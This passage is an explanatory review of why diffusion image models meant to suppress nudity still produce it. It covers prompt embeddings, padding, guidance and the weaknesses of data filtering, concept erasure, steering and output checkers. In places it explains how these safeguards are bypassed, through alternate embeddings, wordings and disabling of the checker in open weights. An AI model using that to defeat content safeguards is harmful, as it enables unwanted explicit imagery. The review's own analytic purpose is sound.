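# Why text-to-image models made to suppress nudity can still produce it

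## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, whose developers released it openly, and the newer FLUX. Such models can draw naked people because they learn from enormous collections of internet images, including pornography. Developers and outside researchers have tried to suppress that ability by cleaning the training data, editing the finished model, steering it while it draws, or putting filters around it. Tests still find nudity in the output, largely because of how a prompt reaches the part of the model that draws.

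Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after applying UCE, an existing edit that rewrites some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that the word "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. Given that word, the edited model returns landscapes and other unrelated pictures. However, the part of the model that draws the image works from vectors, lists of numbers computed from the prompt, and a different vector made the edited model draw nude figures again. Gong and colleagues fed that vector in directly, which a person typing into a website cannot do. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about what the model still has stored than about what an ordinary user will encounter.

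### From words to vectors

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". The tokeniser then adds filler, called padding tokens, until the prompt reaches a fixed length, because computers process a batch of prompts more efficiently when they are all the same length. Stable Diffusion 3 has 77 positions for each of its text encoders, so a prompt this short is mostly padding.

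The text encoder, a neural network, turns these tokens into vectors, one per position. It processes the prompt as a whole, so the vector for "red" can differ between "a red cube" and "a red face". The full set of vectors is the prompt embedding. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three encoders: two versions of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) and T5 (a language model). *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a combined embedding with 154 positions of 4,096 numbers each. A three-word prompt therefore becomes about 630,000 numbers, including filler zeros. The model also gets a short summary vector that keeps only the prompt's coarse content.

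Most of these systems use a text encoder that was already trained. The developers' model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes a "fixed, pretrained" CLIP encoder, so training the image model did not change it. (The earlier research model, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), had a text encoder trained together with the rest of the model.) So the vectors for "nudity" and every paraphrase of it usually come from a network built earlier for another purpose, and most safety work on the image model leaves that network unchanged.

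### From noise to a picture

Generating an image directly in pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues reduced it by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the other, the decoder, turns a latent back into a picture. Stable Diffusion does all its drawing on the latent grid, which is eight times smaller than the picture on each side, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a grid of 64 by 64.

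To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a captioned picture, add random noise to it, and have the network estimate the noise. The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $z$ is the latent of the training picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise added to it, and $z_t$ is the noisy result at timestep $t$, which sets the amount of noise. The caption's prompt embedding is $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate from the network with weights $\theta$. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures, captions, noise samples and timesteps. The formula does not distinguish permitted pictures from prohibited ones, so if the data contain a captioned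 nude, a better estimate on that picture lowers $\mathcal{L}$ just as a better estimate on a picture of a cube does.

Generation starts from a latent of pure noise rather than a picture. A number called the seed determines this noise. Given the prompt "a red cube", the network estimates the noise in the latent, and a small program called the sampler removes part of that noise. This cycle repeats, perhaps 50 times, and the decoder then converts the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

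Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. In Stable Diffusion 3, training mixes picture and noise along a straight line, and the network estimates the direction of travel along it. Esser and colleagues rewrite this objective as noise prediction with a different weight for each timestep, so the account above still applies.

The sampler does not use the network's estimate as it stands. It exaggerates the influence of the prompt, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced and that goes by the name of guidance. At each step the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them. In the notation of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*:

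$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the estimate without a prompt, the bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The result $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ is what the sampler works with. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect; at $\alpha = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary estimate with the prompt; above 1 it overshoots. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight $w$, which equals $\alpha - 1$.)

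For this to work, the network must be trained on empty prompts, so developers blank out some captions. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* reports that 10% were blanked. Esser and colleagues blanked each of their three encoders independently 46.4% of the time, which leaves all three blank in about one training step in ten.

Guidance matters for safety because it amplifies whatever the prompt embedding contributes, intended or not. At a scale of 5, it multiplies the difference between the two estimates by five at each step, including any slight shift towards bare skin. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it can push the image away from a concept.

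### Two ways of connecting text and image

In Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid and then expands it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes a query vector for each region of the forming image, reflecting what the region contains so far, and a key vector and a value vector for each position in the prompt embedding. Each region then receives a mix of the values, with more weight on those whose keys better match its query. Where a cube is starting to form, the values for "red" and "cube" would typically dominate the mix.

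Other layers of the U-Net do not use the prompt directly. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but self-attention, in which image regions exchange information with one another, contributed features of a car in both cases. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the general view that part of what a model has learned about how a thing looks is stored outside the layers that process its name.

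In a U-Net, the image draws on the prompt embedding at every step, but the embedding stays unchanged throughout (*Padding Tone*, 2025). In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the denoising network is instead a transformer that places text vectors and image patches in one sequence and lets every element draw on every other. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3's sequence contains 4,096 image patches and 154 text vectors. Text and image have separate weights, but the attention step processes them together and changes both. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that after a few layers, the vector that began as "red" also carries information about the image so far, which later layers can use to refine the image.

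A suppression method can edit a U-Net by changing only the few matrices that take the fixed prompt embedding as input. In the newer design, the embedding changes as it passes through the network, and there is no separate cross-attention layer to edit. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) notes that many erasure methods built for U-Nets cannot be applied directly to these models. Much of the published evidence on nudity concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model, and may not apply to the newer ones.

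### Five places for a safety measure

A developer who wants no nudity can intervene at five points along this path.

| Measure | When it acts | Where it sits | Result when it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | In the model's weights | A different picture |
| Concept erasure | After training | In the model's weights | A different picture |
| Steering | During the denoising steps | In the sampling program | A different picture |
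| Prompt filter | Before drawing starts | Around the model | No picture |
| Image checker | After the decoder | Around the model | A blocked or blacked-out picture |

Filtering the training data is the most thorough approach, and it takes the most computation. Esser and colleagues used detection models to remove explicit images before they trained Stable Diffusion 3 at scale. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the developers of GLIDE, an earlier model, removed every image with a person in it. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a narrower filter, and training it on the filtered data took 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts associated with inappropriate pictures, through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and roughly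 half as many, 417, from version 2.0. Training takes so much computation that nobody can train many variants to find out which removals made the difference.

Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept. UCE edits the matrices that compute keys and values in cross-attention, while other methods alter the text encoder or the remaining layers of the U-Net. The developer has to specify what to erase, often with a single word. For example, the baselines in *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) use only the keyword "nudity".

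Gandikota and colleagues argued that erasure, unlike a filter, cannot be circumvented even by someone who holds the weights. In a narrow sense this is right, since an erased model has no separate safety part to delete. As a claim that the concept is gone, it has not held up. When Gong and colleagues tested the method from that paper on the I2P prompts, which are ordinary text, a detector still counted 121 exposed body parts, against 646 for the original model. (The detector's categories include feet and armpits, so neither number is a count of nudes.)

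Steering changes the guidance formula and leaves the model's weights alone. Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts add a second text that describes the unwanted content, and push each estimate away from it. Because this happens in the sampling program, it can carry over between architectures more easily than a weight edit. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), which presents a method of this type, includes examples of suppressed nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3. These selected pictures show that the method runs on different architectures, but they are weak evidence that it is reliable.

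The prompt filter and the image checker are separate from the generator. A prompt filter examines the text, or an embedding of it, and blocks the request before image generation starts, but it can misjudge what the model would generate from that prompt. An image checker is a classifier that examines the finished image, so the prompt's wording doesn't directly affect its result. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a checker that replaces images it classifies as explicit with black ones. In the file list of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the checker has its own folder, alongside those for the tokeniser, text encoder, U-Net and autoencoder.

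That layout explains why the checker protected so little once people had downloaded the model. Gandikota and colleagues observe that it was easy to disable because the code and weights were public. Steering can be disabled in the same way. On a hosted service, the company runs every part and users cannot remove any of them, so a filter may do more good there than an imperfect edit to the weights.

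### What "refusing" means here

A diffusion model cannot refuse a prompt on its own, although people often say that one has. Its sampler runs through its steps and its decoder turns the resulting latent into pixels, so every prompt yields a picture of something. Given the word "nudity", the UCE-edited model in Gong and colleagues' test drew a landscape. An explicit refusal, a message that the request breaks the rules, comes from a filter or from a language model that handles the conversation and passes prompts to the generator. The black rectangle from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also comes from a filter, a checker that covers the picture after the model has drawn it.

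What a test shows depends on whether the safety measure is a filter or an edit to the model. A refusal from a public service is evidence about its filters, and the generator behind them may still be able to produce the image. If a model edited to erase nudity returns a landscape instead, the result is evidence about only that prompt's embedding. Other wordings produce other embeddings, some close to the erased one and some far from it, and an edit aimed at one word may not affect them.

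## What the prompt embedding carries

The prompt embedding has one vector per position, but the meaning of a word can be available from more than one of them. Experiments with altered embeddings show that a fragment of a word can carry the meaning of the whole word, and that in some models most of the prompt's content is also available from the positions after the last word. Neutralising only the vector for a concept's name may therefore not suppress the concept.

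Researchers ran these experiments on harmless prompts, about things like pelicans, chairs and city skylines, and did not measure nudity. The mechanisms don't seem to depend on the subject, so it is reasonable to infer that they work the same way for a prohibited concept.

### How a region of the image weighs the words

The standard formula for cross-attention in a U-Net, adapted here from Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, is

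$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=\phi(z_t)\,W_Q,\quad K=c\,W_K,\quad V=c\,W_V$$

Here $\phi(z_t)$ holds the network's features for each image region, and $c$ is the prompt embedding, with one row per token position. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values. Erasure methods such as UCE edit $W_K$ and $W_V$. A token's score for a region is the dot product of the region's query and the token's key, divided by the square root of the vector length $d$. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights add up to one. The region then receives the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

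Suppose a region's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the first token raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. When a word is removed, the region therefore draws more heavily on the remaining tokens instead of leaving a blank in the picture.

Real prompts have many more positions, and most of the weight goes to the start token that CLIP puts before the first word. Yi and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 this token receives more than 0.9 of the weight on average. CLIP computes the vector at each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the start token's vector is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the prompt. If we add a start token with a score of 5 to the example, it gets 0.93 of the weight,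 and the three words get about 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. Without the first word, the start token rises to 0.976 and the other two words get 0.018 and 0.007. Nearly all the freed weight goes to the start token, but everything that distinguishes this prompt from others now comes from the two remaining words.

The example also simplifies the effect of deleting a word from a prompt. The deletion changes the text that the encoder processes, so the vectors of the remaining words can change too.

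### Which token carries the word

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested how a word's meaning is spread over its tokens, mainly with FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX whose main text encoder is T5. The researchers encoded a full prompt, kept the vectors of the tokens under study, and replaced the rest with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. The image model then generated a picture from the result, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judged whether the picture showed the item being studied. They used 1,053 prompts from two standard benchmarks, with five seeds per prompt.

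T5's tokeniser splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". The vector for "lic" produces a pelican on its own, and the other two do not. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" is enough to produce the bridge. In 89% of cases, at least one token's vector could produce the whole item on its own, and usually only one or two could. Some of these tokens, such as the "T" in "T-shirt", have no obvious connection with the meaning, so a token's spelling is a poor guide to what its vector carries.

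The remaining tokens, which made up 52% of the tokens in items with two or more, were mostly dispensable. When Kaplan and colleagues blanked them out in 339 prompts, the share of pictures that matched the prompt rose slightly, from 83.5% to 87.0%.

These numbers do not hold for CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and therefore in much of the research on nudity. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of items could not be produced from any single token, compared with 11% in FLUX. The end-of-text vector did much better, with pictures generated from it alone matching the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full embedding. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the method may account for part of the contrast, because isolating a word's vector in CLIP also replaces the end-of-text vector with an empty one.

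They also took items that FLUX failed to draw and used T5's own decoder to turn the vectors back into written descriptions. The descriptions were accurate in 67% of cases. The vectors for "tuba", for instance, yielded "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece". So an object's absence from the picture is weak evidence that it is absent from the embedding. The same probably holds after most concept erasure, since an unedited text encoder still produces the same vectors for "nudity" whatever the image model does with them.

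### Meaning that leaks between words

A word's vector can also carry information from other words in the prompt. To measure this, Kaplan and colleagues generated two images of each item, one using its vectors from the full prompt and one using a prompt containing only that item. If another item from the prompt appeared in the first image but not the second, they counted this as information flowing between the two items. They found this in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or about 11%. The source came before the affected word about as often as after it, which is possible because T5, unlike CLIP, computes each vector from the whole prompt.

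In most pairs nothing leaked. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" produces a dog that isn't green. But the vector for "pool" produces a pool table in "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool in "a pool by a chair". The vector for "runway" produces a fashion runway when the prompt mentions a businesswoman and an airport runway when it mentions a businessman, even though the user typed neither "fashion" nor "airport".

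The 11% is a rough figure. On a small sample, the vision-language model disagreed with human annotators in 19% of these cases, which is a large error rate for measuring something that happens in one pair out of nine. The 11% also includes harmless connections, such as "old" affecting "man" in "an old man". Without pairs like that, the rate was 6.5%.

When leakage does occur, it can determine what appears in the picture. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that had produced images of the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. For example, "bats fly around a baseball stadium" had produced baseball bats. They replaced the ambiguous word's vectors with vectors computed from a short phrase that left out the misleading context ("bats fly"). Wrong readings fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev, a slower version. The wrong meaning was evidently already in the vector,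 and the image model drew it. Because they chose prompts that had already failed, these rates don't measure how often ordinary prompts fail.

Results from Spingarn and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. They replaced each word's vector with an average of its vectors from many unrelated sentences, all with the word in the same position. This average keeps the word's own meaning and its place in the prompt but loses what the other words contributed. In blind comparisons with ordinary pictures, another model, Gemma-3, rated the pictures made from these averages no worse in about 65% of cases for most combinations of image model (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2) and benchmark.

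That is just short of parity. In the reverse comparison, ordinary pictures were no worse in 70% to 90% of cases. Context-free vectors did worse on long prompts (42% to 57%, depending on the model) and on prompts that asked for text in the picture (24% to 37%).

Both groups tested FLUX-schnell, so different models cannot explain the apparent conflict. But the findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Spingarn and colleagues showed that the image model can usually manage without context in its vectors. This is less surprising because Kaplan and colleagues detected no leakage in 89% of pairs, and those pairs had little context to lose. When a vector contains a neighbour's meaning, the image model uses it, and removing that meaning repairs the picture.

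If this applies to nudity, the concept could reach the image model through the vector for its own name or through the vectors for words that would be innocent in other contexts. None of these studies measured how often the second case occurs.

The sufficiency result does not hold for older models. With context-free vectors, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced pictures at least as good as its ordinary ones in only 0.2% of cases, and Stable Diffusion XL in 4%. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net, and a controlled comparison partly supports them: with the same T5 encoder, a transformer reached 68% and a U-Net 26%. But 26% is still far above 0.2%, so using CLIP as the encoder probably lowers the rate too. Averaging over unrelated sentences also removes the prompt's content from the end-of-text vector, which CLIP-based models rely on heavily.

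### The end-of-text token

CLIP processes text from left to right, so the vector for "dog" in "a dog on a beach" cannot contain information about the beach. The end-of-text token comes after all the words, so its vector can reflect the whole prompt. CLIP's training also matches this vector with pictures, which makes it a summary of the text.

Yi and colleagues tested how much the summary matters by swapping end-of-text vectors between prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They did this for 3,000 pairs, some as simple as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", others full sentences. When they combined the words of "a brown chair" with the end-of-text vectors of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird, though some of the brown carried over. They suggest that the end-of-text vectors settle the object's shape early on, and that the words can still affect its colour.

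After the exchange, pictures only tend to follow the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors. One measure uses a question-answering model to estimate how well a picture fits a prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures scored 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors and 0.33 for the prompt that supplied the words. Pictures from ordinary prompts, whose words and end-of-text vectors belong together, scored 0.90, so many of the pictures made after the exchange evidently fitted neither prompt well.

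Another test, which avoids this conflict between two prompts, shows that either the word vectors or the end-of-text vectors can convey much of the prompt alone. When Yi and colleagues set all the word vectors to zero and kept the end-of-text vectors, the score was still 0.75. When they did the reverse, it fell to 0.54.

They also swapped the end-of-text vectors only where the network computes keys, or only where it computes values. When only the keys changed, the picture stayed close to the original prompt, at 0.71 against 0.24 for the other prompt. When only the values changed, the picture matched the two prompts almost equally, at 0.37 and 0.40. This fits the formula, in which keys affect only how much each position contributes and values supply what enters the picture. Changing the keys also has little effect because the start token takes most of the weight.

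The prompt has most of its effect early in denoising. When Yi and colleagues removed the prompt for the last 20 of 50 denoising steps, the pictures were almost identical to those made with the prompt throughout, with a similarity of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means no difference. When they used the prompt for only the first ten steps, the similarity was still 0.84. Overall shapes form first, and fine detail comes later, mostly from the image itself. A steering method that starts late would therefore act after the main shapes have formed.

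Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found the same duplication in Stable Diffusion XL. They used the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat", for which the model often puts the accessories on the wrong animal. The vector for "dog" alone often produced a dog in sunglasses, so leakage is not confined to T5. The end-of-text vectors alone produced pictures much like those from the full prompt. To get the accessories right, Hu and colleagues changed the word vectors and also replaced the end-of-text vectors, which still contained the accessories, with those from a plainer prompt, "a cat and a dog". Changing only one word's vector in a model like this therefore leaves another copy of the word's meaning in later vectors.

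### Whether padding carries meaning

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tokeniser fills unused positions with end-of-text tokens. "A blue bird" has three word tokens after the start token, which leaves 73 of the 77 positions for end-of-text. So when Yi and colleagues swapped the end-of-text vectors, they swapped the padding as well. To test whether the number of end-of-text positions mattered, they repeated the prompt's words so that fewer remained. The pictures then followed the words more closely, so part of the end-of-text vectors' influence comes from their number. The first few end-of-text positions also had more effect than the later ones.

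Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, likewise claim that CLIP's padding carries meaning. Language models normally use a mask to keep padding out of the computation, but CLIP's text encoder doesn't, so the words affect the padding vectors that follow them. When they blanked out the positions holding the words of a short prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced the object the prompt described. Blanking the first eleven positions after the start token removed the object, but blanking positions 40 to 76 made little difference. They show this with example pictures and give no success rates.

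*Padding Tone* appears to contradict them. It reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, which also use CLIP, ignore their padding. The researchers tested 500 prompts with ten seeds each, using the replacement method that Kaplan and colleagues later adopted. They compared sets of pictures using KID, a statistical distance that is near zero when two sets look alike. For Stable Diffusion 2, blanking the padding gave a distance of 0.02 from the ordinary pictures, while keeping only the padding gave 31.

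The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different models and define padding differently. Yu and colleagues count every position after the words as padding, including the end-of-text token. *Padding Tone* treats that token separately and finds that it carries nearly all the information. With only the end-of-text vector, Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.31 for similarity between picture and prompt, against 0.33 with the full embedding. For version 1.x, measurements by Yi and colleagues support Yu and colleagues.

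| Model | Text encoder | What the padding carries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP, already trained | The prompt's content, in repeated end-of-text vectors | Yu and colleagues; Yi and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2 and XL | CLIP, already trained | Very little, apart from the end-of-text token | *Padding Tone* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX | CLIP and T5, already trained | Almost nothing at first, visual information during drawing | *Padding Tone* |
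| LDM and LLaMA-UNet | Trained for the image model | The prompt's content | *Padding Tone* |

*Padding Tone*'s explanation is only partly convincing. It suggests that padding stays empty when developers reuse a finished text encoder, and acquires meaning when they train the encoder for image generation. This fits the models in the last row of the table. In LLaMA-UNet, which attaches an adapted language model to a U-Net, the padding reproduced the ordinary pictures better than the words did. But it doesn't fit Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also reuses a finished encoder and whose padding still carries meaning. The type of padding may matter more. When a padding position is filled with an end-of-text token, it contains the token whose vector CLIP's training turned into a summary.

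Yu and colleagues also seem to disagree with Yi and colleagues about whether the words or the padding in the embedding matter more, but both results can be true. Yu and colleagues found that the words matter more when they blanked equal numbers of positions, while Yi and colleagues found that 73 padding vectors together matter more than three words.

The findings also differ on what the padding carries. Yu and colleagues associate the words with a picture's content and the padding with its style, because they could turn a picture of a waterfall into a cartoon by taking the padding from a description of that style. In the bird and chair experiment, however, the picture showed the object from the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors. A plausible explanation for both results is that the padding repeats whatever its own prompt contained, which would be mainly style for a description of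 a style and a bird for a prompt about a bird.

The text encoders in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 put almost no information in the padding, and blanking it before drawing starts barely changes the picture. These models also update the text vectors while drawing, so a second experiment in *Padding Tone* replaced vectors before every attention block at every denoising step. Pictures that FLUX drew from the padding alone had a similarity of 0.72 to the ordinary ones, compared with 0.46 when every position held blank padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy style but did not match the scene well.

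The image model seems to use the empty padding positions to store visual information that it computes while generating the image. This information isn't there yet when the embedding leaves the encoder, so inspecting the embedding at that point would not reveal it, and a method that only alters the encoder's output would miss it.

### Adding and subtracting meanings

Hu and colleagues also found that adding or subtracting the vectors could change what the model draws. When they added the embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a hat" at the position of the object word and every position after it, Stable Diffusion XL drew a dog with a hat. Subtracting a vector could remove an object from the picture. They report that the difference between "queen" and "king" points in almost the same direction as the difference between "woman" and "man", with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means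 an identical direction.

The cross-attention formula helps to explain why addition works. Values come from multiplying the embedding by a fixed matrix, so the value of a sum is the sum of the values:

$$(c_{\text{dog}}+c_{\text{hat}})\,W_V = c_{\text{dog}}W_V + c_{\text{hat}}W_V$$

A single position can therefore deliver two meanings at once. The formula does not guarantee a sensible picture, however, because the softmax and the later layers are not linear.

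The evidence consists mostly of selected examples. Hu and colleagues report the 0.998 alongside a plot of the vectors compressed to a few dimensions. If they measured it after the compression, the result is weaker than it looks, because vectors line up more easily in fewer dimensions. Their finished method adds the vectors of a noun and its attributes into one. It outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for assigning attributes to the right objects, which gives the idea some practical support.

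Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Multiplying the vector for "fluffy" by a larger or smaller number made a toy rabbit more or less fluffy, and mixing the vectors for "dog" and "cat" in changing proportions gradually turned one animal into the other. They also decomposed the embedding of "a photo of car" and found a direction that changed the car from outdated to sporty, although the prompt contained neither word.

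A concept in this space is therefore better thought of as a direction than as a single point. Many embeddings can contain some of it, including mixtures that match no ordinary sentence. If nudity works the same way, neutralising the vector for one word would leave many other vectors that point partly towards it.

### Why "no" may not remove anything

Writing "no" before a word in a prompt does not subtract that word's vector. In "no hat", each word has its own token and vector. Cross-attention cannot give "hat" a negative weight, because softmax weights are always positive. The negation works only if the text encoder changes the vectors or the image model combines the two words correctly.

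CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so a word's vector can't reflect a negation that comes after it. The vector for "hat" is identical in "a hat is on the table" and "a hat is not on the table", because the encoder computes it only from the start token, "a" and "hat". Only the vectors from "not" onwards can differ, including the end-of-text summary. In "no hat", the negation comes first, so the encoder could in principle produce a different vector for "hat". T5 can change the vector for "hat" with either word order.

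CLIP's summary may not reflect the negation. Spingarn and colleagues review earlier research which found that CLIP registers individual concepts but is largely insensitive to word order and to the relations between words. Negation depends on the relation between "no" and the word it applies to. CLIP also learned from captions, which mostly describe what a picture contains, so its training data contains few examples of a word that signals an object's absence.

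The newer transformers may do better, because they can infer some of the sentence structure themselves. Even with context-free vectors, they could distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". But the benchmarks in that study have no category for negation, and none of the experiments in this section measured it separately. There is good reason to expect that "not X" can still supply X in CLIP-based models, but these experiments don't show how often that happens.

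Adding "no nudity" to a prompt is an unreliable safeguard because it puts the word "nudity" into the embedding. A negative prompt avoids this problem because it contains only the unwanted concept, without a word for "no".

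## How suppression methods change a model

To suppress nudity, a developer first has to define it with pictures or words. Data filtering, gradient ascent and task vectors use pictures, while negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion, the fine-tuning method ESD and the matrix edit UCE use words, often only the word "nudity". If these word-based methods also suppress nudity requested in other words, that is largely a side effect.

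### Filtering the training data

To filter a collection, developers score every picture with a classifier and discard those that score too high. The training procedure stays the same.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 skipped this step. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the creators of LAION-5B, the collection of web images behind the model, labelled potentially inappropriate pictures but left them in so that users could decide whether to use them, and the model's developers kept them. As a result, the model produced nudity even for prompts that didn't ask for it. Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using neutral two-word prompts that differed only in the country. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan it was over 75%. The training data had the same skew. Of the 100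 images closest to the Japanese prompt, 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% across the countries.

A filter reduces this problem, but even a good classifier misses many explicit pictures in a training set as large as Stable Diffusion's, which had 2.32 billion captioned pictures. If 1% of them were explicit and a classifier caught 99% of those (both figures are invented for illustration), about 232,000 explicit pictures would remain. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also remove more harmless pictures of people.

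In the I2P test by Gong and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model trained on filtered data, produced 485 exposed body parts, 25% fewer than the 646 from version 1.4. These totals include feet and armpits, which a filter for explicit pictures doesn't target. Detections of female breasts, genitalia and buttocks, which I will call explicit detections, fell by 41%, from 258 to 151.

The remainder may come partly from missed pictures and partly from image models' ability to combine things they learned separately. A model trained on swimwear photographs, statues and close-ups of skin may be able to approximate a nude without having trained on one. It is hard to tell how much this ability contributes, because separating it from the effect of missed pictures would take a large training set known to contain no nudes.

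The filter for version 2.0 also applied only to the image model's data, so it did not touch what the text encoder had already learned. Schramowski and colleagues found that the skew between countries persisted in that version, and that nudity was more frequent than in version 1.4 with their steering method. Combining the filter with steering worked better still. (Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so this is not a clean test of filtering.)

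They nevertheless advise against removing all explicit pictures from the training data, because steering relies on the model's knowledge of what to avoid. This concern is reasonable for a company that controls the sampler, but it matters much less to a developer who publishes the weights, since users can then run the model without steering.

### Steering during generation

Ordinary guidance compares the estimate for the user's prompt with the estimate for an empty prompt. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted content. If $c_S$ is the embedding of that description, the sampler works with

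$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)+\alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)\big)=\alpha\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-(\alpha-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)$$

At a guidance scale of 5, the sampler takes five times the estimate for the user's prompt and subtracts four times the estimate for the unwanted text. It does this at every step and for every prompt, so a picture of a red cube changes too.

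Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, tries to be more selective. It keeps the empty prompt and computes a third estimate for the unwanted text, which is a list of 20 terms that includes "nudity", "violence" and "drug use". The sampler then uses

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)$$

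Here $\gamma$ is the correction, and $\mu$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each element of the latent. That number is 0 where the prompt's estimate exceeds the unwanted text's estimate by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two estimates, up to a cap of 1. (The paper's formula takes a maximum here, but its text describes a cap.) The aim is to correct only the parts of the latent that are heading towards the unwanted content.

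Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weak one applies the correction only after 15 of about 50 steps, and the strongest applies it from the start. They chose the delay to preserve the picture's composition, but tests by Yi and colleagues suggest that much of the picture is already in place by step 15. Schramowski and colleagues report that the medium setting tends to turn a nude into someone in a bikini, and that stronger ones add more clothing, such as a dress.

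They ran each setting on the I2P prompts in the "sexual" category and had classifiers flag inappropriate pictures:

| Method | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35% |
| SLD, weak | 23% |
| SLD, medium | 14% |
| Negative prompt | 12% |
| SLD, strong | 9% |
| SLD, maximum | 6% |

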